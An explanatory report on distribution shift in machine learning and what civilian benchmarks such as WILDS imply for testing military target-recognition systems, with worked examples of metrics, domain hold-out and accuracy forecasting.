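# What civilian evidence on distribution shift can tell defense evaluators about military perception systems

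## Why a good test score may not hold in the field

A machine learning model often performs worse when the data it processes in use differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Civilian researchers have measured its effects in public benchmarks, in hospitals and on roads. Much less is publicly known about its effects on military perception systems, the software that finds and identifies objects in images, radar returns and other sensor data. Defense evaluators still have to judge those systems, usually from tests that cover only some wartime conditions.

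### How developers build and test a perception model

A perception model does up to three jobs. Detection finds an object and locates it, usually by drawing a box around it. Classification assigns the object a type, such as truck or missile launcher. Tracking links the detections in successive frames, so that an operator sees one vehicle moving down a road instead of forty separate sightings. Military engineers use the name automatic target recognition (ATR) for software that detects or classifies military objects. It may work on photographs, infrared video or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms images by combining echoes collected as the sensor moves.

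Developers teach a model to recognize a tank by giving it labeled examples, not by writing rules for what a tank looks like. Each example pairs an input x, such as an image, with the correct answer y. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation. An engineer therefore cannot tell from inspecting them how the model will treat an unfamiliar scene. Standard training, known in the technical literature as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average error on the training data.

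Before training begins, developers set some of the data aside, typically 10 to 30 percent by the guidebook's account, and keep it out of both training and tuning. The score on this held-out test set is their estimate of how the model will do on new data. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, give the reasoning in symbols. The true error of a model h is

$$R(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y],$$

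the probability that h gives the wrong answer on an example drawn from the data distribution D. Nobody can compute this, because D is usually unknown. So the evaluator counts the model's mistakes on a finite test set, divides by the number of examples, and uses that fraction instead.

The substitution works only if the test examples come from the same distribution D as the examples the model will process later. Randomly splitting one image collection makes the test set resemble the training set, but it doesn't make either set resemble images from the field.

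*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), written at MIT Lincoln Laboratory for Pentagon evaluators, distinguishes two ways a test set can give a misleading score. If the test set is too small, the score will vary from one sample to the next, and more data will steady it. If it is too narrow, the score will be too high or too low, and the evaluator won't know which. More data of the same sort will then make the score more consistent without correcting the error.

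In a well-known example from 2021 (the date comes from a later Military Times account), Air Force Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described an experimental target recognition program that did well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. When the testers switched to data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but the program's confidence scores stayed around 90 percent. The program was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence did not match how often it was right. Simpson blamed the training data.

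Simpson's account is thin evidence. He gave no accuracy figure for the first condition, so the size of the drop is unknown, and the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Military Times, retelling the story in 2026, attributed the 25 percent figure to "real conditions", though Simpson had described a test. The account does show how bad the mismatch can get, and that an operator may not be able to detect it from the model's confidence.

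### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each input x occurs together with each label y. It equals p(x)p(y|x), the frequency of each input times the chance of each label given that input. It also equals p(y)p(x|y), the frequency of each label times the chance of each input given that label. Each standard kind of distribution shift changes one factor in one of these products and keeps the other fixed.

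**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the civilian example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A military counterpart would be a tank detector trained on desert imagery and deployed in a snow-covered forest. The correct label for a tank is the same in both places, but the model saw few or no images of snow-covered forest in training.

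**Label shift** is a change in p(y) without a change in p(x|y), meaning that some types of object become more or less common but each type looks the same as before. In medicine, a pandemic can cause label shift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes how an outbreak can raise the probability that a patient with given symptoms has the disease, which also changes the best possible predictor.

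Suppose a model flags 90% of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other trucks. In a test set of 1,000 vehicles, half of them launchers, it raises 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are right. In a district where only 2% of vehicles are launchers, it raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones per 1,000 vehicles, so only about 27% of its alarms are right. This share is called precision, and the share of launchers found, still 90%, is called recall. Accuracy, the share of all vehicles the model classifies correctly, rises from 92.5% to 94.9%, because most vehicles in the district are ordinary trucks and the model classifies 95% of those correctly. A claim that performance held or fell therefore means little unless the evaluator names the metric.

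**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the right answer for the same input changes. In an example from the same medical survey, certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays that radiologists might earlier have labeled bacterial pneumonia could, after 2020, instead be COVID-19 pneumonia. A battlefield equivalent would be a truck model that only the enemy drives until friendly forces capture several dozen and use them. The trucks look the same in images, but "hostile" is now sometimes the wrong label. Collecting more images from before the capture would, if anything, make the problem worse.

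The term "label shift" is used in slightly different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates it with the appearance of a new class, whereas *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes it as a change in p(y). The new-class case deserves separate attention from military evaluators because, if the enemy fields a vehicle that was missing from the training labels, an ordinary classifier has no correct label for it and will assign it to one of the existing types.

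These categories still apply to larger and newer models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks), uses the same three and reports that such models can still make unacceptable errors under shift. For drone and satellite imagery, *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even foundation models built for such imagery may be robust to some shifts but not others.

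### Data as a mixture of domains

The three definitions are exact but hard to use on a test range, where several things change at once and no one can write down p(x) for a forest. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a public benchmark of ten datasets, use a description that an evaluator can fill in with counts. They divide the data into domains. A domain is a source or condition within which data are alike: one hospital, one camera, one region. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the data as a whole are a weighted sum:

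$$P = \sum_d q_d P_d$$

The weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d, and the weights add up to one. The weights differ between training data and field data.

In subpopulation shift, every domain in the field also appeared in training, but in different proportions. Koh and colleagues usually measure performance in this case by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the domain where the model does worst. In domain generalization, the model has to perform well in domains that were absent from training, such as a new hospital or a wildlife camera in a new location. The distinction is less clear when a domain appears only a handful of times in training. One of the benchmark's satellite datasets has both problems, because its test images show familiar regions in new proportions and were taken years later than any in training. On every dataset they kept in the benchmark, Koh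 and colleagues found that models trained with standard methods performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution.

The formula also covers the types of shift described earlier. A larger share of snowy images is a covariate shift, and more weight on a region with many launchers is at least partly a label shift. The captured trucks have to be treated as a new domain because the relationship between image and label has changed.

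A model's overall accuracy under a mixture is the same kind of weighted sum, the sum of q_d a_d, where a_d is its accuracy in domain d. A hypothetical detector might be right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in snow.

| | Share clear | Share snow | Calculation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 | 91.5% |
| Winter campaign | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 | 70.5% |

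The model is the same in both rows. The performance gap, in-distribution minus out-of-distribution performance, is 21 points of accuracy, and all of it comes from the weather. It equals the 60-point change in the share of clear days times the 35-point difference in accuracy between clear and snow. A bigger test set with the same mix would not have revealed the problem. With 10,000 independent images in the 90/10 mix, the 95% margin of error around 91.5% is about half a point either way, which leaves 70.5% far outside the interval.

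Reporting the two scores separately would have helped. Brown and colleagues recommend measuring performance on subsets of the test set even when nobody knows how common each condition will be. A planner who has both scores, 95 and 60, can recalculate the overall score for any weather forecast.

That repair has limits. Suppose 30% of the campaign takes place in clear weather, 50% in snow, and 20% in blowing dust, which the test set never included. Clear weather and snow contribute 58.5 points, and dust contributes anywhere from 0 to 20, so overall accuracy could be anywhere from 58.5% to 78.5%. Evaluators can narrow this range only by testing in dust or finding a good argument from other evidence. The calculation also assumes that accuracy is the same in all snow. If the 60% came from light snowfall on a single range, it may be a poor guide to accuracy in a blizzard, or on a parked vehicle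 under half a meter of snow.

So a test score should be reported with the conditions under which it was obtained. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this argument for deployed AI in general, treating the specified domain as part of any claim about a system's performance. Its example is the operational design domain of an automated driving system, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. Without further evidence, good results inside that domain don't support any conclusion about driving outside it.

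### Who tests military systems, and who uses the results

Test and evaluation (T&E) is how a defense ministry tests a system and judges whether it is fit for use. In the United States it has two main parts. Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and the contract, and engineers use the results to fix the design. Operational testing checks whether a military unit can carry out its mission with the system, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines it as testing under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of its service. Above these agencies, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees selected programs and reports on them independently. The director's oversight list had 173 programs in fiscal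 2025, down from 265 a year earlier, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that aircraft testing has traditionally followed a strict order. A system must pass developmental testing before it moves on to operational testing, and it must pass that before it is cleared for fielding. If it fails developmental testing, it goes back to the engineers. This order makes less sense for a perception model that developers keep retraining as conditions change, and the committee concluded that the established process was not designed for AI.

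Program managers use test results, as do the officials who decide whether a program moves to its next phase. Operators need them too, and Brown and colleagues urge evaluators to tell operators which conditions a test covered. The clear-and-snow detector shows why this matters. A program office that requires 90% accuracy would pass it at 91.5%, but a unit using it in a snowy winter would get only 70.5%. Outsiders now have less access to results. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Director's office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026.

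### Why evaluators look to civilian evidence

Evaluators seldom have enough data to test a system in every condition that matters, although the instruction calls for operational tests across the full range of natural environments, including relevant extremes. In its guidebook's discussion of simulation, the Department of Defense says that live tests will probably supply only a small subset of the inputs and conditions of interest. Photographs of Russian or Chinese missile launchers, from many angles and in many kinds of weather, are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians, which carmakers can collect by sending out cars. The data the military has in bulk are often of one type, such as overhead imagery. Developers of self-driving cars can also draw on fleets that keep sending back new data, but the National Academies committee expected many forward-deployed units to lack the bandwidth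 for that.

Civilian work is therefore of interest, because researchers have tested the same models at new hospitals and in new cities and published the results. Brown and colleagues encourage defense evaluators to follow the civilian machine learning community's lead on test practice. Evaluators can borrow its methods fairly safely, but borrowing its findings is riskier. For instance, a drop in performance measured between hospitals may not predict the drop between a test range and a front line. An enemy will change paint, decoys and tactics to defeat a perception model, whereas hospitals don't choose scanners to defeat diagnostic models. Secrecy also keeps most outsiders from checking the military numbers. It is an open question how much of the civilian evidence still applies given those differences, and which parts of it an evaluator with a small set of field data can rely on.

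## How WILDS measures performance drops and what it found

WILDS is a good place to start with the civilian evidence because its data, splits, code and trained models are public, so outsiders can check the results. Koh and colleagues took ten datasets that specialists such as ecologists, pathologists and crop scientists had already collected. They divided most of them so that the test data came from sources not seen in training, and in several they scored a model by its performance on the group it handled worst. They measured how far the performance of models trained by standard methods fell under these shifts.

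### Ten datasets, divided by domain

| Dataset | Task | Domains | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a wildlife photo | 323 cameras | New cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Spot tumor in a patch of a tissue slide | 5 hospitals | New hospital |
| RxRx1 | Identify which genetic treatment cells received | 51 laboratory batches | New batches |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 lab tests | 120,084 structural families | New families |
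| GlobalWheat | Find wheat heads in field photos | 47 photo sessions | New continents |
| CivilComments | Flag toxic online comments | 16 groups, by identity mentioned and by label | Score on the worst group |
| FMoW | Classify land use in satellite images | 16 years × 5 regions | Later years, score on the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate wealth from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural | New countries, score on the worse of urban and rural |
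| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | Thousands of reviewers | New reviewers, score near the bottom of the range |
| Py150 | Complete a line of computer code | 8,421 code repositories | New repositories |

The wildlife photos come from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. Developers use a validation set to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. Because these validation photos come from cameras not used in training, developers can check performance at new locations without using the test set. Two more sets contain photos the 243 training cameras took on other days, and these measure performance at familiar locations. Photos from a single burst always stay in the same set because they are nearly identical.

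The tissue slides come from only five hospitals, all in the Netherlands. Three supplied the training data, the fourth the validation data and the fifth the test data.

### What to compare the new score with

A wheat detector trained on images of European fields scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from North America and Australia. (The score for an image is the number of correct boxes divided by the total of correct boxes, missed wheat heads and false alarms.) The shift may not explain all of the 26-point difference, because farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, and overlapping heads are hard to tell apart. Even a detector trained on local images might do badly there.

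The subtraction mixes two effects, and a little notation separates them. Let S(A, B) be the score of a model trained on data from A and tested on data from B. Then

$$S(\text{home},\text{home}) - S(\text{home},\text{new}) = [S(\text{new},\text{new}) - S(\text{home},\text{new})] + [S(\text{home},\text{home}) - S(\text{new},\text{new})]$$

The first bracket is the performance drop caused by the shift, since the test images are the same and only the training data differ. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two places. Koh and colleagues therefore argue for measuring in-distribution performance on the test distribution where possible. They describe five ways to get an in-distribution score.

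The cleanest comparison is *test-to-test*, which trains a second model entirely on data from the new domains and scores it there. This fully controls for the difficulty of the new domains, but it needs about as much labeled data from them as the original training set contained, and none of the ten datasets had that much.

*Mixed-to-test* is the less demanding version. The researcher replaces some of the training data with an equal amount from the new domains, then scores the model on the rest of the new data. For wheat, Koh and colleagues moved half of the images from every test session into training. Accuracy on the remaining half rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so about 14 of the 26 points came from the shift and most of the rest from harder fields. This method may understate the drop caused by the shift, because the model has to fit both the old and new domains.

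*Train-to-train* scores the original model on fresh data from its own training domains. Most developers use this comparison because it takes little extra work, but it doesn't control for differences in difficulty between the training and test domains. That matters less when there are hundreds of domains and the test domains are chosen at random, as with the cameras.

The *average* comparison, for data with subgroups, measures the gap between the overall average and the worst group's performance, but it doesn't control for difficulty either. A *random split*, which shuffles all the data together before dividing it, has the same weakness. Koh and colleagues used it only for the molecules, to match an earlier benchmark.

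Train-to-train can also understate the effect of a shift. On the laboratory cell images it gave a drop of 6.0 points, from 35.9% to 29.9%, while mixed-to-test gave 9.9, because the test batches happened to contain more of an easy cell type. In a side experiment with Amazon reviews, a model trained on four product categories, none of them clothing, got 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, which an evaluator would have reported as no drop. Yet a model trained on clothing reviews got 83.0% on clothing, nearly eight points higher. A target recognizer that scores as well in open desert as on its home range may have the same hidden loss, if vehicles are easier to see in the desert.

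An evaluator deciding whether to accept a system needs only its score in the new place, but someone who has to fix the system also needs to know why the score dropped. At the wheat sessions in Kansas, local training data raised accuracy from around 50% to around 70%, so collecting more local images would have helped. At one session in Arizona, accuracy was only 34.7% even with local data. Strong contrast and wheat heads hidden under leaves made those images hard for any model, so a program office facing a similar problem might do better to change the camera or the viewing angle.

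### The measured gaps

All the scores below come from standard training, and higher is better throughout.

| Dataset | Metric | Comparison | In distribution | Out of distribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
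| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Average accuracy over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
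| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

Every dataset shows a drop, but the rows shouldn't be ranked against each other because the metrics differ and the three largest gaps, for toxic comments, tumors and Amazon reviews, come from comparisons that don't control for difficulty. The four mixed-to-test rows are the strongest evidence that the shift itself lowered performance. They show losses of roughly 10 to 16 points on the three datasets scored by accuracy, and a lower correlation on the fourth.

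The camera-trap result depends heavily on the metric. F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each species, and macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rarely photographed species counts as much as the ocellated turkey, the most common animal in the collection. At new cameras, macro F1 fell by 16.0 points, while accuracy fell by only about four, from 75.7% to 71.6%. As with the launchers among ordinary trucks, accuracy depends mostly on the most common labels, and about a third of the photos contain no animal, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy could miss most of the loss.

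The satellite image results show how shifts in time and region can combine. Koh and colleagues found large differences between regions only on the later images. On images from the training years, the model did well in Africa, with 69.1% accuracy, although Africa had among the fewest training examples. On images from 2016 onward, accuracy in Africa was 32.3%, while every other region stayed between 55% and 60%. Testing each region on the older images, and then testing the later images only on a worldwide average, would have missed the drop in Africa, because the average fell only from 59.7% to 53.0%. A test program that varies season and location one at a time could miss a similar drop.

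The performance drop also varied widely among new sites, which an average does not show. In the mixed-to-test comparison for wheat, it ranged from 1.2 points at a site in Saskatchewan to 31.0 at the Arizona site. Some of the 21 sessions have fewer than 20 test images, so individual figures are rough, but no one could have predicted the Arizona result from the Saskatchewan one. Koh and colleagues could not establish which factors drove the differences, though growth stage, an obvious candidate, did not seem to be a main cause.

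### One recipe, ten different tumor detectors

Koh and colleagues trained the same network on the tumor data ten times, changing only the random starting values of the parameters and the random order of the training images. The 70.3% accuracy at the new hospital is the mean of those ten runs, which had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If the distribution of results were roughly bell-shaped, about one pair of runs in four would differ by ten points or more.

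The spread comes from the models, so more test images would not reduce it. The test set already has 85,054 patches. If these were independent observations, the margin of error for a single model would be about 0.3 points, but they are not independent because they were cut from ten slides.

Developers also can't tell which models will do well at a new hospital from their scores at the training hospitals. When Koh and colleagues chose training settings by performance at the training hospitals, the resulting models averaged 98.7% accuracy there, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. At the fifth hospital, which was new to the models, they averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so models with nearly identical scores at the training hospitals differed by several points at the new one. Using the fourth hospital for validation didn't solve the problem, since scores varied much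 less there than at the fifth.

The tumor data are an extreme case. Across the datasets other than the two scored on small subgroups, the standard deviation between runs averaged 2.6 points out of distribution and 2.0 in distribution. Still, an evaluator has to test the exact model that will be fielded. If the contractor retrains it, even with the same data and settings, earlier test results from a new location may no longer apply.

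### Training methods meant to close the gap

Standard training ignores which domain an example came from. Koh and colleagues tried three of the many proposed methods that use this information. Two work on the network's features, the numbers that its last layers compute from each input. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the features' means and covariances. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The third method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), concentrates training on whichever domain currently has the largest error.

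The training methods designed to handle distribution shift mostly failed to beat standard training. At the new hospital, CORAL averaged 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%, compared with 70.3% for standard training. On the camera traps, CORAL gained a little, scoring 32.8 against 31.0, while IRM fell to 15.1. The clear exception was toxic comments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. Most of that gain was possible with a simpler method, since showing the model equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments gave 69.2%. Rebalancing is therefore an easy first step, but it can only help a neglected group if the training data includes that group.

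Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reached a similar result on different data in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets and nine training methods, and trained 45,900 networks. Many of the shifts were artificial, such as rotated digits, or were changes from photos to cartoons and sketches. Carefully implemented standard training matched or beat the specialized methods, and on four datasets its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best previously published result.

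Those four comparisons somewhat overstate how well standard training does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers on two of the datasets, as well as data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped or recolored copies of the images. The testbed itself is fairer evidence, because every method used the same network for a given dataset and got the same number of attempts at finding good settings. Its results suggest that some of the progress reported in earlier papers came from better networks or luckier tuning.

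Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that many researchers did not explain in their papers how they had chosen their settings. A developer can choose them on held-out data from the training domains, or by leaving out one training domain at a time and averaging the results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept a benchmark as valid if the developer chose the settings on the test domain itself, which amounts to peeking at the test data. Defense contracts should include the same rule, because an evaluation site no longer tests a model under new conditions if the contractor has tuned the model on imagery from that site.

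### What unlabeled data changed

Images are often easier to collect than labels. Hospitals accumulate slides that no pathologist has marked, and satellites photograph places that no one has surveyed. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten datasets without changing the labeled data or the metrics. Where possible, it included unlabeled data from the test domains so that models could adapt to those domains before evaluation.

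The tested methods fall into three groups. The first trains a model to produce similar features for data from old and new domains. In self-training, a model labels the new data and then learns from those labels. In self-supervised pre-training, a model first learns from unlabeled images through an artificial task, such as grouping altered copies of the same picture, and then trains on labeled data.

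| Out-of-distribution score | Tumor (accuracy) | Satellite (worst region) | Camera traps (macro F1) | Wheat (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no augmentation | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Standard training with augmentation | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 | not run |
| Noisy Student (self-training) | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 | not run |
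| Standard training with the extra data labeled | not run | 58.7 | 44.0 | not run |

The improvement was large for tumor detection. Augmentation alone, without any unlabeled data, raised accuracy by 11 points. Its random color changes happened to resemble the real shift, since hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. SwAV, which uses the unlabeled data, then raised accuracy to 91.4% and cut the standard deviation between runs from 7.4 points to 2.0.

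Results on the other datasets were weaker. The satellite model gained at most three points. No method helped on the camera traps, where the unlabeled photos came from cameras other than the test cameras. On wheat, the only detection task, both methods that Sagawa and colleagues could apply did worse than standard training. To check for programming errors, they ran the methods on an older benchmark that shifts from photos to sketches. Nearly all of the methods beat standard training on that artificial shift, but this success did not carry over to the real shifts in these datasets.

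The last row of the table, which matters most for planning a collection budget, shows that worst-region accuracy rose to 58.7% when the extra satellite images had true labels. That is a gain of about 24 points over standard training, compared with three points for the best method that didn't use those labels. A ministry may well have plenty of unlabeled imagery from a theater of war, but on this evidence it should not count on that imagery to replace labeled examples, especially for detection.

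### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

In July 2026, the WILDS home page still presented version 2.0 as its update. The benchmark's code did not change between January 2024 and April 2025, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Researchers continue to use the data. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) keeps the official five-way division of the cameras.

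Progress since 2021 has been much greater on the tumor data than on the camera traps or satellite images. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 96.7% on the tumor data, against 88.7% for standard training, using a method that pulls together features of the same class from different domains. The same method raised macro F1 on the camera traps only from 31.3 to 32.7. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another method, which learns how images vary between domains and trains the model to ignore that variation. It gained more than 20 points over the best competing methods on tumors and about one point on satellite images. Researchers have largely closed the tumor gap, partly because its main cause is known and easy to imitate. Nobody has a comparable description of what changes between camera locations.

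The 96.7% score shouldn't be ranked against Koh and colleagues' results, because the network that achieved it had already learned from a large collection of ordinary photographs, while they trained theirs only on tissue patches. The benchmark's rules put the two kinds of entry on separate leaderboard tracks for this reason.

Foundation models make the problem harder. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the internet, did poorly on both the camera traps and the satellite images without further training, and that fine-tuning on the benchmark's training data helped substantially. A foundation model may do well because its enormous training set already included the supposedly new domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) warns that such leakage often compromises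 these tests and calls for harder ones. Imagery that a ministry has never released is unlikely to be in a commercial model's training set, which makes it valuable for testing such a model.

### Why WILDS cannot say how often large drops occur

Koh and colleagues' first condition for including a dataset in WILDS was that a realistic shift substantially hurt a standard model's performance. They required this because a benchmark for better training methods needs a problem for those methods to solve. All ten datasets therefore show drops, and the "ten out of ten" in the table of gaps can't be used to estimate how common such drops are.

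WILDS left out several real shifts that caused little or no drop in performance, and describes them in its appendix. A model trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 scored at most 1.1 points lower on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on those later years. On Yelp reviews, the largest loss over time was about three points. Models that recognize which kinds of object appear in dashcam images showed little or no drop at new locations and at night, though locating the objects may be harder.

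WILDS excluded other candidate datasets for different reasons. In data on police stops in New York, a model predicting whether a pedestrian carried a weapon had a precision of about 13% for Black pedestrians and 36% for white pedestrians. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians made no difference, so distribution shift did not explain the disparity. Koh and colleagues did find a gap on a genetics dataset, but they excluded the dataset partly because their model could not fit all the cell types even when it trained on them.

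Dividing the ten admitted datasets by the total number examined would not give a valid rate, because the datasets were not a random sample of the shifts that occur in deployment, and researchers tend to study applications where they already suspect problems.

Selection also affected the size of some drops. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for the tumor test because its slides looked the most different from the rest. Average accuracy at the fourth hospital was 84.9%, which is slightly inflated because they stopped training when accuracy there was highest. A hospital picked at random might well have produced a smaller drop than 22.9 points. Defense evaluators can learn from WILDS that a model that scores well in the places it was trained on may lose 10 or 20 points in a new one, but they cannot use it to estimate how likely their own system is to do so.

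### Hold out whole domains

The practical rule for testers is to keep entire domains out of training and never to split a collection image by image. The molecule data are the simplest example. Average precision was 34.4% when Koh and colleagues split the molecules at random, but 27.2% when they kept whole structural families out of training. Both results came from the same type of model and the same collection, and a developer who split at random would have reported the higher figure.

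The error is easy to make with military data. Suppose a ministry films 12 vehicles at five ranges and extracts 100,000 frames. A random split puts one frame in the training set and the next, taken a fraction of a second later, in the test set. A model can then score well by memorizing the vehicle, the track it drove on and the lighting.

Which domains to hold out depends on the claim being tested. To test whether the system recognizes other vehicles of the same type, the tester should hold out individual vehicles. Testing whether it works in new terrain requires holding out whole test ranges, and testing whether it works with a new sensor requires holding out a sensor. Because shifts can compound, as they did in the satellite images, at least one test should combine the changes expected in use, such as an unseen vehicle at an unseen test range in a new season.

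With only five ranges, holding one out for testing removes a fifth of the ranges available for training, and the result depends heavily on which one is held out. The tester can instead train on four ranges, test on the fifth, and repeat until each has been the test range once. Koh and colleagues did something similar with the poverty data, their second-smallest dataset, by rotating groups of countries through the test set. Rotation produces five scores, and the spread between them is as useful as the average. It requires training the model five times, so the contractor has to cooperate or hand over the training code and data. A ministry that buys only the finished model can still collect test images at a range the contractor has never used.

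## Predicting performance in conditions that have not been tested

Holding out whole domains shows how a model performs in places where the tester has collected data. A ministry may also want to estimate accuracy in a country where it can't film vehicles, or in a season that hasn't come yet. Researchers have tried to forecast accuracy in new conditions from evidence that is easier to collect, such as other models' scores or unlabeled images. Some of these forecasts are very accurate, but each rests on an assumption that an evaluator usually can't check without labels.

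### A line through many models

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied how closely a model's score on familiar data predicts its score on new data. For each pair of familiar and new conditions, they trained many different models on the familiar data and scored them on test sets from both conditions. They plotted each model as a point, with its familiar score on the horizontal axis and its new score on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a line, evaluators can use that line to predict another model's new score from its familiar score.

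Raw percentages don't fit a straight line well because they can't go above 100. Miller and colleagues therefore converted them with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. The fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}) + b.$$

Suppose an evaluator has tested three detectors on a home range and in snow, and has tested a fourth only at home. (The numbers are invented.)

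| Detector | Home accuracy | Probit | Snow accuracy | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.15 |
| B | 90% | 1.28 | 71% | 0.55 |
| C | 95% | 1.64 | 81% | 0.88 |
| D | 98% | 2.05 | not tested | |

The line through A, B and C has a slope a of about 0.9 and an intercept b of about −0.6. For D, it gives 0.9 × 2.05 − 0.6 = 1.245, which converts back to 89%. A line through the raw percentages would give 85%.

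This method requires labeled snow images to score the first three detectors, and anyone who has those images and a copy of D can test D directly. The line is more useful for planning. In this example, raising home accuracy from 95% to 98% would raise accuracy in snow by about eight points. Forecasting accuracy in dust would require a separate line and labeled dust images.

On satellite images from later years, the line fitted 162 models with an R² of 0.98, where 1 means that every point lies on the line. Changing the network's size, the training time or the amount of training data mostly moved models along the line. The fit was looser for camera traps at new locations. R² was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs, and 0.54 for models trained on camera-trap photos alone. The two groups also followed different lines, so an evaluator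 who fitted a line to one group could misjudge the other.

### Where the line fails

The tumor data, in which identically trained detectors varied widely at a new hospital, show no precise linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and at the new one. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and heavy data augmentation only reduced it.

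One possible cause of the spread in out-of-distribution scores is that many of the tissue images closely resemble each other. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on small everyday photographs by building sets from many altered copies of a few originals. The spread grew much more when they built the test set this way than when they built the training set this way. A military test set with thousands of frames of a dozen vehicles could have the same problem.

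Miller and colleagues' mathematical model suggests another condition, that the direction of the shift be independent of the models under test. In it, each class of object forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. Simple classifiers then fall close to a line, and the fit improves with more input dimensions. The proof requires this independence, and Miller and colleagues note that the pattern can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, as an enemy might when choosing camouflage.

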